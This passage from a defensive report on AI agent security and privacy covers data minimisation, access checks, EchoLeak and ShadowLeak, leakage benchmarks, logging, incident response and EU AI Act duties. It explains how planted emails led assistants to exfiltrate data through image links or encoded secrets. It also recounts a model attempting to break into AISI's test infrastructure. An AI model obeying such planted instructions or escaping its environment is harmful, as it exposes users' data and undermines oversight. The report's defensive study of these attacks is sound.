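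An operator that rents its model cannot undo this, but it can avoid making the problem worse. If it fine-tunes the model on customers' emails, the model may reproduce one customer's email in an answer to another. The operator can instead keep the emails in a document store, where it can check who is asking and delete an email on request.

A developer can limit memorisation with differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much any one training record can affect the finished model. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

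Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the bound fails. Suppose training without Anna's email has a one in a million chance of producing a model that prints her phone number. With ε at 2 and a negligible δ, adding her email can raise that chance to at most e² in a million, or about 7.4 in a million.

The usual method of training a model with differential privacy caps how far each example can move the weights in one step, then adds random noise to the combined movement. The noise makes the model less capable. Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, has an ε of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google said its abilities were similar to those of models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier.

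The unit of protection here is a single sequence. If Anna's number appears in ten, the exponent grows from 2 to 20 and the bound no longer gives her useful protection.

Differential privacy in training does not protect data in the context window, such as a user's mailbox, because its guarantee covers only the training set. A model trained this way can still read a bank statement and copy it out exactly, which is often what the user wants. Adding noise to the mailbox itself would not help much either, because it would make details such as phone numbers wrong. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) rejects local differential privacy, which adds noise to each user's data, for a related reason. The noise is the same whatever the setting, so a user's clinic would get the same damaged data as a stranger.

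### Documents the person asking may not open

When a company connects an assistant to its shared files, the harness may search a single index of those files through its own account, which can read everything. If an employee asks what the sales team earns, the search can find the salary list and the model can answer from it. This can happen without anyone deceiving the model, because it has no reliable way to determine what that employee is allowed to see.

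Maiti describes a two-week test by Shapira and colleagues in which an agent gave 124 email records, some sensitive, to someone who had no right to them. The agents in the test tended to serve whoever was speaking to them, owner or not.

The harness controls access at retrieval by identifying the user and searching only the documents that user could open directly. It must check current permissions, because an index can still hold a copy of a document after the user has lost the right to read the original.

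The check has to come before the text enters the context window. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, argues that a filter on the answer acts too late because the model has already read the document. For instance, a model that has read the salary list might tell the employee that two colleagues earn noticeably more, without repeating a figure that a filter would recognise.

Summaries are harder to check because one summary may draw on documents that different people are allowed to read. If Liu's design cannot trace every fact in such a summary to its source, it shows the summary only to the owner. It also returns "not found" for both missing and forbidden records, so the response does not reveal that a forbidden record exists.

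### Memory carried between conversations

An assistant with long-term memory may learn something in one conversation and use it in another. Many products separate memory by user, but this doesn't separate the different groups one user belongs to. For example, what Ben wrote privately to the assistant's owner should not appear in a thread that also includes Anna.

Liu attaches to each note the set of people who were present when the assistant recorded it. If V is the set of people in the current conversation, a note enters the context window only if

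V ⊆ audience(note)

A note from the private exchange has the audience {owner, Ben}. The software can retrieve it when the owner and Ben talk again on any channel, but not when Anna is present. If the software cannot determine who is present, it retrieves only public notes. FIDES's confidentiality labels apply the same logic when data leaves the agent, while Liu applies it before the model reads anything.

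The rule also limits the spread of notes planted by an attacker. A hostile note can reach only people who were in the conversation where it was planted, but that includes the owner, whom it may still mislead. In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden note entered the context window. The rule guarantees this result if applied correctly, so the test mainly shows that the software did so. The rule also blocks some harmless uses. If Anna and Ben each told the owner the same news separately, the assistant cannot mention it when both are present.

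A different problem arises when the assistant writes to an outsider for its owner. Over several months, the owner may have told it about income, illness and a divorce, but a letter to a landlord may need only the income figure. If the software counted the landlord as present, it would withhold that figure along with the rest. A person or a system has to judge which facts belong in the letter.

Models make that judgment inconsistently. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) invented ten people with an average of 147 personal facts each and had models write messages for them to doctors, employers, landlords and others. After one task, GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts in messages where they did not belong. This rose to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when the model attempted each task five times.

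Small risks add up in this way over many messages. If a fact slips into an unsuitable message with probability p, the chance that it does so at least once in n such messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

assuming the messages are independent. At p = 1%, the chance passes 60% after 100 messages. Telling the models to protect privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing.

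### EchoLeak

Access checks would not have stopped EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using an employee's email and files. Copilot opened only material the employee was allowed to see, but the data then left through an unintended route.

The attacker needed only to send the employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. It followed instructions in the email and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software requested that address automatically, as it would to show a picture, and the request carried the details out. The employee did not have to click anything and would have seen at most a broken image.

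Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the failure through four boundaries:

1. Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions passed the email, which read like a business request to a person.
2. Copilot put a stranger's text in the same context window as internal documents, where it could influence what the model did with them.
3. A filter removed outside links from answers but missed one way of writing them.
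4. The display was allowed to load content only from approved addresses, but an approved Microsoft service would fetch other addresses on request and so passed the data on.

According to SC Media, the attack could reach Outlook email, OneDrive storage, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chat history. Aim Security, which found the flaw, writes in *EchoLeak* that the attack could reach any data in the model's context, but nothing beyond it.

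Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies made it public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips incoming external content of embedded images and the kind of link involved. An organisation can also set Copilot to ignore all external email, but this makes it less useful as an email assistant.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and found no sign that anyone had used it against a customer. The flaw is still strong evidence that a defended commercial product could leak data in this way. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier flaw in Copilot, found in February 2024, in which a planted email caused Copilot to collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. That version leaked data only if the user clicked the link, and Microsoft fixed it in July 2024.

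Similar flaws have appeared since. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which a planted email could make ChatGPT's research agent search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an outside website. OpenAI fixed it in early August 2025. GCVE (2025) lists an information disclosure flaw in Copilot for Word from October 2025.

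### Closing the ways out

EchoLeak's last two boundaries were attempts to close outbound channels, the ways data can leave a system. These channels include sending email, loading a picture, previewing a link and looking up a web page.

The safest approach is to remove any channel the product does not need. Amazon closed a similar leak in its business assistant by no longer displaying links. If the product needs a channel, the operator can restrict it to an allow-list of destinations, but EchoLeak shows that the operator must also check what each approved destination does with a request. An approved service that fetches any address it receives can pass data to any site on the internet.

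The restriction also has to apply where the request starts. ShadowLeak's request came from OpenAI's servers, so only OpenAI could have blocked it, and it might never have appeared in the records of the user's browser or company network.

Even if the attacker is shut out and every recipient is genuine, an email assistant can still tell the right person too much.

### Agents that share too much

Two tests from 2026 measure this kind of disclosure in office work. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated agents that had to write to a superior, a colleague or an outside partner. By default, each case mixed four pieces of information the message needed with four the recipient should not get.

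Among nine models, the share of cases with at least one wrong disclosure ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. DeepSeek-R1's low rate is less impressive because it passed on only 53% of the information the recipient needed. GPT-5 passed on 93% and made a wrong disclosure in 27.8% of cases. Across the tests, agents that passed on more of the needed information also tended to leak more.

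*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for newer models. It tested 12 agents on 936 tasks, using working copies of services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate, and the agent includes a sensitive background-check record in its message to the hiring manager. No task asked for protected information, but some indirectly encouraged agents to disclose it, for instance by asking for a briefing that would make sense on its own.

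| Test | What counts as a failure | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues, 8 models | A personal fact appears in an unsuitable message at least once, with five attempts per task | 14.8% of facts | 69.1% of facts |
| Fu and colleagues, 9 models | A message contains at least one sensitive item | 15.8% of cases | 50.9% of cases |
| Guo and colleagues, 12 agents, one attempt | At least one protected fact reaches the wrong recipient | 32.5% of tasks | 94.4% of tasks |
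| The same agents, five attempts | The same, in any attempt | 46.0% of tasks | 98.5% of tasks |

The rates are not comparable with one another. Those in the last two rows are higher than an operator should expect in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak and did not show the agents the privacy rules that the judge applied. The differences between agents are more informative. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks in Claude Code and 43.6% in OpenClaw, so the software around the model also affects how often it leaks. All 12 agents completed more than 93% of the tasks, so task completion is a poor indicator of how well an agent protects personal data.

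The agents leaked data that looks sensitive less often than other data. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit-card details and 29.4% of US Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. A clinic appointment in a calendar looks more like a booking than a medical record, so an agent may well treat it as a booking.

### Giving the agent only what the task needs

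AirGapAgent, which Bagdasarian and colleagues designed at Google, takes most of this decision away from the agent that talks to the outside world. It uses two models:

1. The user states the task, such as booking a table for dinner.
2. A minimiser, which sees the task and all the user's data but nothing from the restaurant, selects the data that the task needs.
3. A second model talks to the restaurant. It has only the selected data, perhaps a name, a phone number and a food allergy.
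4. If the restaurant asks for something else, the system can put the request to the user, who approves or refuses it.

In contextual integrity terms, the user's task sets the receiver and the purpose before any outsider can misrepresent them. The designers tested this approach against context hijacking, in which the other party invents circumstances, such as an emergency, that would make a disclosure appropriate. CaMeL protects its planner in a similar way.

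The test used 20 invented users with up to 26 personal details each. With Gemini Ultra, an ordinary agent withheld 94% of the private details from a party that simply asked for them, and 45% from one that used hijacking. AirGapAgent withheld 97% in both cases. But without an attack, it provided only 88.7% of the details the task needed, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary agent.

Those figures come from the easier part of the test, which used multiple-choice questions. On the full set, with open-ended questions and hijacking, AirGapAgent withheld 84%. Some details also disclosed others, as when an email address revealed a name.

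The minimiser depends on a clear task. When the designers gave it only a broad area, such as health or scheduling, instead of the specific task, average protection without an attack fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. For the email assistant, "Reply to the manager about Thursday's call" is specific enough, but "answer anything urgent" is too vague, as it was for CapLite. The harness could run the minimiser again for each reply, taking the recipient's role from the user's contacts. But the subject of the reply would still have to come from the incoming email, so a hostile sender could influence what the minimiser selects.

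### Redaction and its errors

Redaction removes personal details from text, usually by replacing them with placeholders such as "[PHONE 1]". An operator can redact documents before the model reads them, or redact the model's answers before sending them. Redaction software searches for fixed patterns, such as the digits of a card number, and often uses a small model to find names and addresses.

A tool that replaces personal details with placeholders can miss some of them, and the risk grows with the length of the text. If it catches 98% of details and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 50 in a long email thread is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The tool can also remove information the task needs. For example, an assistant given only placeholders cannot determine whether two different addresses belong to the same client.

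The harness can keep a list of the real values and restore them when the model makes a tool call. This lets the assistant send a contract to "[EMAIL 1]" without reading the address. But a deceived model could put "[CARD 1]" into a message to a stranger, and the harness would fill in the card number. The harness therefore has to check the recipient before it restores anything.

Even perfect detection of names and numbers would miss much of what counts as a leak under contextual integrity. "She can't do Thursday because of the chemotherapy" contains no name or number, but the manager who reads it will know who she is.

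Output filters can also miss secrets that leak indirectly through a model's ordinary answers. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) measured this leakage in eight commercial models. The researchers put a secret number in each model's context window, told the model never to reveal it, and asked for unrelated work. All eight models refused every direct request for the number. The researchers then trained a small model to guess the secret from each model's ordinary answers. It recovered two-digit secrets every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four-digit secrets 82% of the time from Opus.

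The likely cause is that a model told to protect a number avoids using it, so what is missing from its answers reveals information about the number. The attack recovered 64% of the digits from Opus when the prompt included a long confidentiality policy, but did no better than guessing when it had a one-line instruction. An attacker needs many answers from the same model and must know the length of the secret. The attack learned nothing useful from two of the eight models about secrets of four digits or more. Its advantage over a judge that only reads the text was smaller for personal facts stored in a memory. At the same false positive rate of 2.4%, the trained attack identified 14.0% of the facts and the judge identified 8.2%.

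Prompt injection makes the leak much worse, because the attacker can tell the model how to encode the secret. In a test on a realistic personal agent, such an attack recovered complete Social Security numbers in about 74% of trials with Opus. A filter looking for the number would have missed it because it was encoded. The harness can prevent this leak by keeping the number out of the context window and entering it directly into the tax form or bank page that needs it.

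## Logging, monitoring and responding to incidents

When an attack gets past an operator's defences, staff have to find out what the system did, what caused it and who else the attack harmed. They depend on logs from the run, because the context that led to a wrong action normally disappears when the run ends.

### What a useful record contains

A record of an agent's run is a list of timed events that share one run number. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the harness is the natural place to write the record, because the agent's actions pass through the harness. The agent should not have permission to change the record. Otherwise, an attacker who hijacks the agent could make it delete the evidence.

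The table gives an invented record for the morning when the email assistant read the delivery notice.

| Time | Event | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|
| 08:02:10 | The run starts | The user's account and request; the versions of the model, system prompt and tools; permission to read, search and send |
| 08:02:12 | Tool call: fetch unread mail | The 20 messages returned, each with its sender and the exact text the model received |
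| 08:02:13 | Injection detector | Its version, its threshold of 0.50 and a score for each message; message 14 scores 0.31 |
| 08:02:18 | Tool call: search mail | The search terms "password" and "bank account"; the six messages returned |
| 08:02:21 | Approval check | No request to the user, because the current rule covers only attachments |
| 08:02:22 | Tool call: send mail | The recipient's address and the full text sent |
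| 08:02:30 | Answer to the user | The summary as the user saw it |

*Record keeping*, a guide to the European Union's rules on logs, recommends recording inputs, outputs, timestamps and user changes. Operators of agents also need to log the arguments of each tool call, because an entry such as "sent an email" is of little use without the recipient.

The versions matter because a developer can update a rented model and change the assistant's behaviour while the operator's code stays the same. The permissions show whether the agent broke a limit or used access that somebody had given it. The detector's entry must show whether a message passed the check or never went through it. An alarm for missing verdicts is an easy way to notice that a safeguard is off, as Anthropic's biology classifiers were for 11 months in contractors' chats.

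When a user approves an action, the harness should store what the approval screen showed as well as the approval. Choi and colleagues tested forged records that made harmful code changes look safe to the person approving them. A log containing only the approval would not show that the person had been misled.

Logs should include separate entries for the agent's memory that record the source of every note it saves. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can keep acting on a false note long after the source is gone. If the operator deletes its logs before the agent deletes its notes, nobody will be able to trace an old note to the message that planted it.

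The harness can also store the model's written reasoning. An investigator should treat this reasoning as a clue rather than proof, because the attacker may have manipulated the model that wrote it.

### Finding the message behind a theft

Suppose the user's bank reports a suspicious login three days later, and the user asks the operator whether the assistant had anything to do with it. An investigator could proceed as follows:

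1. Search the user's recent runs for messages to addresses the user had never written to. This finds the message sent at 08:02:22.
2. Look for the earliest appearance of that address in the run. It is not in the user's request or the system prompt. It first appears in message 14, the delivery notice, along with an order to search for passwords. The white paragraph is easy to read in the log because the harness stored the text the model received.
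3. Replay the run with the same versions and inputs, using imitation tools that send nothing. Then replay it without message 14.
4. Check why the defences failed. The detector's score was below its threshold, and the approval rule did not cover plain messages.
5. Search other users' records for the same sender, wording and destination.

The replay is necessary because all 20 messages were in the context window together, so any of them might have triggered the search. The address in message 14 makes it the most likely cause. A single replay isn't enough because an agent given exactly the same task twice may produce different results, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. If the assistant searched for passwords in 17 of 20 replays with message 14 and in none of 20 without it, the investigator could be confident that message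 14 was the cause.

With a less detailed record, the investigation would stop early. A log of only tool names would show that the assistant had searched the mailbox and sent a message, which it does every day. Even with a complete record, investigators may not be able to replay the incident if the developer has withdrawn the model version the assistant was using.

Some attacks also can't be traced to a single message. If an attacker poisoned a system's memory gradually, as in the attack Check Point Research tested, an investigator would have to start from the notes in the context window and follow each one back to the session that created it.

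### From a record to an alarm

In the invented run, the theft was complete 12 seconds after the user's request. Only an automatic check that runs before the tool call could have prevented it. Slower methods can detect the theft afterwards and limit how many other users the attack affects.

Automatic rules are conditions written in code. For example, a rule might hold any message to a new address if the same run has read a stranger's email and searched for passwords. Such a rule takes almost no time to apply and gives the same result on the same record, but it detects only what someone anticipated.

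A language model can review whole runs and flag actions that don't fit the user's request, including ones that no rule describes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used such a reviewer to look for models cheating in its tests. It revised the reviewer several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cases of cheating that staff had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats its counts of detected cheating as lower bounds, and an operator's count of detected attacks is also best read as one.

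In one of those tests, a mistake in the set-up had made the task impossible. The model tried to get into AISI's test infrastructure by writing and running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked nothing. Conventional security monitoring can therefore catch an agent's misbehaviour even when it wasn't designed for agents.

A reviewing model also reads whatever the attacker wrote, so the same tricks can work on it as on the injection detectors described earlier. It should run separately from the agent, with no tools of its own. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 interviews with experts to examine how the ability to oversee AI systems could decline. In a later report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute found that the most capable models are becoming harder to oversee.

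Operators can also have people read a sample of runs that nothing flagged. Suppose a service has 10,000 runs a day and one of them is a theft. A random sample of 100 runs has a 1% chance of including it. If only 200 runs read outside mail and wrote to a new address, and the theft is among them, a random sample of 100 from that group has a 50% chance of including it. A smaller random sample from the full set is still worth keeping, because it may turn up a problem the operator did not know to look for.

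Alarms then go to a reviewer, who decides which are real and which need action first. The order matters because most alarms about rare attacks are false, as calculated earlier. For example, an agent that is still sending mail comes before one that wrote a strange summary yesterday. The reviewer needs the run's record attached to the alarm, a list of other accounts with the same signs, and authority to pause activity without waiting for a meeting.

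Operators often have no plan for responding to alarms. A participant in one of the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". A plan can be a short list that shows, for each type of alarm, who is in charge, how long that person has to make a decision and which steps they may take on their own.

### Containing the damage

Containment comes before repair, because a repair can take months. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak about four months after Aim Security reported it. Until the repair is ready, an operator can reduce the danger only by switching something off.

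- **Revoking credentials** cuts off the services that an agent or a thief can reach. It is quickest if a separate program holds the keys, as in Maiti's design, because staff can then withdraw them in one place.
- **Pausing a tool** stops one kind of action. The email assistant could keep reading and summarising while the operator turns off sending, either for everyone or only in runs that have read outside mail.
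- **Banning an account** stops a user who attacks the system, but not the stranger who sent the delivery notice. Banning the account that sent the stolen mail would punish the victim.
- **Removing planted text** prevents the attack from starting again. Staff have to delete the notice from every mailbox it reached, along with any memory notes that came from it.

Staff should save the record of the run and the exact versions of the system prompt and other components before they change anything. Otherwise, an emergency edit to the system prompt could stop the attack but make it impossible to reproduce.

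Containment can also harm users. If the operator turns off sending for every user after one false alarm, thousands of people lose a service they depend on. Operators can limit this harm by using rules that automatically pause only a narrow group of actions and having a person decide on anything wider.

### Repairing the cause

A repair should address the cause that the investigation found. In the invented theft, lowering the detector's threshold to 0.30 would catch message 14, but a slightly different wording might score 0.29, and the lower threshold would flag more harmless mail. Requiring the user's approval before any message goes to a new address would block the theft however the attacker worded the notice. The operator may want both changes, but the approval rule would prevent more thefts of this kind.

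The operator then turns the incident into a test case. It replaces the real emails with invented ones, keeps the planted paragraph and adds several rewordings of it. It also includes a harmless delivery notice with a genuine request, such as choosing a delivery time, so that a system cannot pass by ignoring all such mail. The assistant must handle these cases correctly over repeated runs before any change of model, prompt or tool goes live. Without this test, a later update could reintroduce the vulnerability without anyone noticing until the next theft.

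The people whose mail the assistant forwarded need to know what it sent, and the log is the only reliable record. The model's developer and the mail tool's supplier also need enough detail to fix their own parts of the system.

### What appears only across many accounts

A check on one run can find a forbidden request, a message to a blocked address or a tool call outside the agent's permissions. Other attacks look ordinary in each account, and the operator can detect them only by comparing accounts.

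Suppose the stranger sent the delivery notice to 5,000 users of the email assistant, and 40 assistants obeyed it. Each of the 40 logs shows one message to an address that the user had never written to, which is common. It is much more unusual for 40 users' assistants to write to the same new address in one morning. A query that counts users per new address would put this one near the top of its results. There may be an innocent reason, such as a conference that has just opened registration, so a person should check before the operator blocks the address permanently.

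Attackers can spread their attempts across many accounts. If an operator investigates any account with more than 20 blocked requests a day, attackers can try 150 variations a day through 30 accounts, five on each, and stay below the limit. To connect the accounts, the operator has to look for something they share, such as a payment card, a registration email or unusual phrasing.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. The accounts asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage activity on several social media platforms. They also had it extract usernames, remove links and format data for spreadsheets. Many marketing departments make the same requests, so a classifier that reads one exchange at a time would be unlikely to flag them. The accounts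 also asked ChatGPT to write and polish their work reports, which revealed how the group tried to protect its operations.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. The network used both prompts typed by hand and an automated chatbot. In another case, a user described tactics against critics of China. Investigators looked beyond OpenAI's logs to public sources and found online activity that matched part of the description.

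Operators can also use outside evidence to find malicious accounts. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the company banned a cluster of accounts whose activity overlapped with that of threat groups the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had described. In at least one case, someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from the email address they used to register for ChatGPT.

A single operator sees only part of an attacker's operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers seldom stay on one platform and that some use different AI models at different stages of their work. If an operator bans attackers without sharing what it found, they may simply move to another service.

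The company chose these cases to publish, and they concern users who misuse a model. They show that comparing accounts can expose organised abuse, but they include no detection rate and little evidence about how well operators find indirect injections.

### The gaps that practitioners report

Rao and colleagues broadly surveyed these difficulties in AI 800-4, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' comments into six categories of monitoring, and the team did the same with passages from the papers.

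| Category | What it checks | Example for the email assistant | A difficulty reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Are summaries as accurate after a model update? | Correct answers for comparison are late, expensive or missing |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent | Do searches finish on time? | Logs are scattered across infrastructure |
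| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent and useful to people | Do users understand what they approve? | Many people ignore surveys, and unhappy users are likelier to answer |
| Security | Where attackers could harm or misuse the system | Did an email trigger an unwanted tool call? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and standards | Does it keep the logs the law requires? | Laws differ between places and keep changing |
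| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system benefits people broadly | Does it change how colleagues deal with each other? | A harm spread over thousands of people may not show in any one case |

An operator needs to monitor several metrics for security. For example, a sudden drop in completed tasks might come from a bad update or from planted text that stops the agent from working.

The reviewed papers focused more on security than the workshop participants did, and less on how people use the systems. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that problems such as users ignoring a warning get too little attention in published research.

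Participants said there were no trusted standards for monitoring tools or methods, and that it was often unclear what to measure. Measures also depend on how a system is used, which makes it difficult to build one tool for everybody. For example, a bank's chatbot and a coding agent need different definitions of an unusual action.

Scattered logs are a serious problem for agents. For the email assistant, the developer may hold the model's logs, the operator the harness's logs, and the mail tool's supplier the tool's logs. In a case like ShadowLeak, the customer's logs may show nothing. A shared run number would help, but the companies must also be willing and legally able to exchange records. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that personal data in logs and privacy promises to business customers can both prevent such exchanges.

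The difficulty grows when one agent delegates work to others. Communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant, so investigators may have to reconstruct the order of messages. The Frontier Model Forum adds that monitoring designed for actions that people start may not suit long jobs with several sub-agents.

Reporting an incident is also difficult. One participant said it was "unclear still" where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security flaw. Public incident databases use different criteria and depend heavily on news coverage. Companies have little incentive to report, because disclosure exposes them to blame while mostly benefiting others.

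The study collects practitioners' comments and arguments from papers, so it cannot show how common each gap is. The workshops took place a year and a half ago, and some tools have surely improved since. NIST's summary, *New Report*, still lists basic questions as open, including how often to monitor and how to combine automated checks with human ones.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for logging, monitoring and incidents, mainly for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit, and systems that are part of products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. An ordinary email assistant would probably fall outside both groups, but one that sorted job applications could be high-risk.

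Under the Act, an operator that sells an assistant under its own name is a provider, even if another organisation built the system for it. An operator that uses somebody else's assistant in its work is a deployer.

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result. It does not mention tool arguments or prompt versions, though a provider could hardly identify risks in an agent without them. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically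 Generated Logs*.

Article 72 requires a provider to follow a written plan for collecting and reviewing information about how its system performs after sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) dropped a provision for a binding template and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary one.

That regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and changed the timetable. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards.

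| Duty | Current date |
|---|---|
| Logging and log retention, Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| Logging and log retention, Annex I systems | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |
| Monitoring after sale and incident reports, Articles 72 and 73 | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Commission guidance on the monitoring plan | Due by 2 September 2027 |

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, the changes brought forward the duties in Articles 72 and 73 for some Annex I products. Providers of these products therefore have to report serious incidents before the law requires them to build in the logs that would explain those incidents.

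A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest permitted dates depend on the harm:

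- 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which harms people in several member states.
- 10 days for a death.
- 15 days for other serious incidents.

The reporting deadline can run from when the deployer learns of the incident. If a hospital waits ten days before telling the system's provider, the provider may have only five days left to report, so contracts should require immediate notice. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

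The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This gives an operator a legal as well as a practical reason to save the old versions before repairing anything.

Reports normally go to the national authority where the incident happened. Under the 2026 changes, some providers report to the Commission's AI Office instead, including many whose systems run on their own general-purpose models. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and the Commission has published a form for them, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

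On 26 September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidance on reporting serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), nearly two months after the AI Act's deadline for final guidance. The draft covers how Article 73 of the Act fits with reporting duties under other EU laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. A single leak of personal data could trigger more than one of these duties.

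It is unclear how many systems Articles 72 and 73 cover today, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those the European Union postponed. The amended Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. But the reporting duty itself is in force, and the text contains no general exception for the months before the postponed rules apply. A provider would therefore be taking a risk if it relied on the postponement and the exemption to argue that it has nothing to report yet.

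## Keeping records without exposing the people in them

The record that let an investigator trace the theft to the delivery notice also contains the other 19 emails from that morning and the messages about passwords and bank accounts. An operator with thousands of users keeps such records for all of them in one store. Staff can read it, thieves can copy it, and courts can order the operator to preserve it or hand it over.

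These risks grow with the retention period. A service that handles 10,000 runs a day and deletes its records after 30 days holds records of about 300,000 runs at any time. If it kept them for two years, it would hold 7.3 million, nearly all from people who had nothing to do with an attack. But under the 30-day limit, an investigator would find no record of a theft discovered 45 days after it happened.

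Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action from September 2026, in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy because people at outside companies review millions of conversations.

### Thirty days or none

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days. The rule applied even to business customers whose agreements had until then said that Anthropic would store nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one works. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that stolen customer credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for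 abnormal behaviour.

According to Anthropic, its customers generally understood this argument, but many in regulated industries still could not accept the rule. Some work under laws that restrict who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. A company that lets another vendor store its data may also have to notify its own customers and change its contracts. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models.

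In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), OpenAI says that retention requirements conflict with many organisations' security obligations and with their commitments to the people they serve. Short retention also helps because once a record is deleted, nobody can steal it or force the operator to hand it over.

OpenAI was competing for the same customers, so it had a commercial reason to take this position. It also agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks appear only across several interactions. By then, the two companies mainly disagreed about who should hold the records of those interactions.

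### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can override an operator's retention policy, as happened to OpenAI in 2025. The New York Times had sued the company for copyright infringement in late 2023, and the news publishers in the case wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551* (Wang, 2025) records that the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, had refused a request in January to preserve all the output logs. Wang had also asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

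The order of 13 May 2025 required OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most business use of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls a model. If a user on one of these plans deleted a conversation that June, it disappeared from their account, but OpenAI had to keep a copy. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. It also did not affect API customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no stored data from them to preserve.

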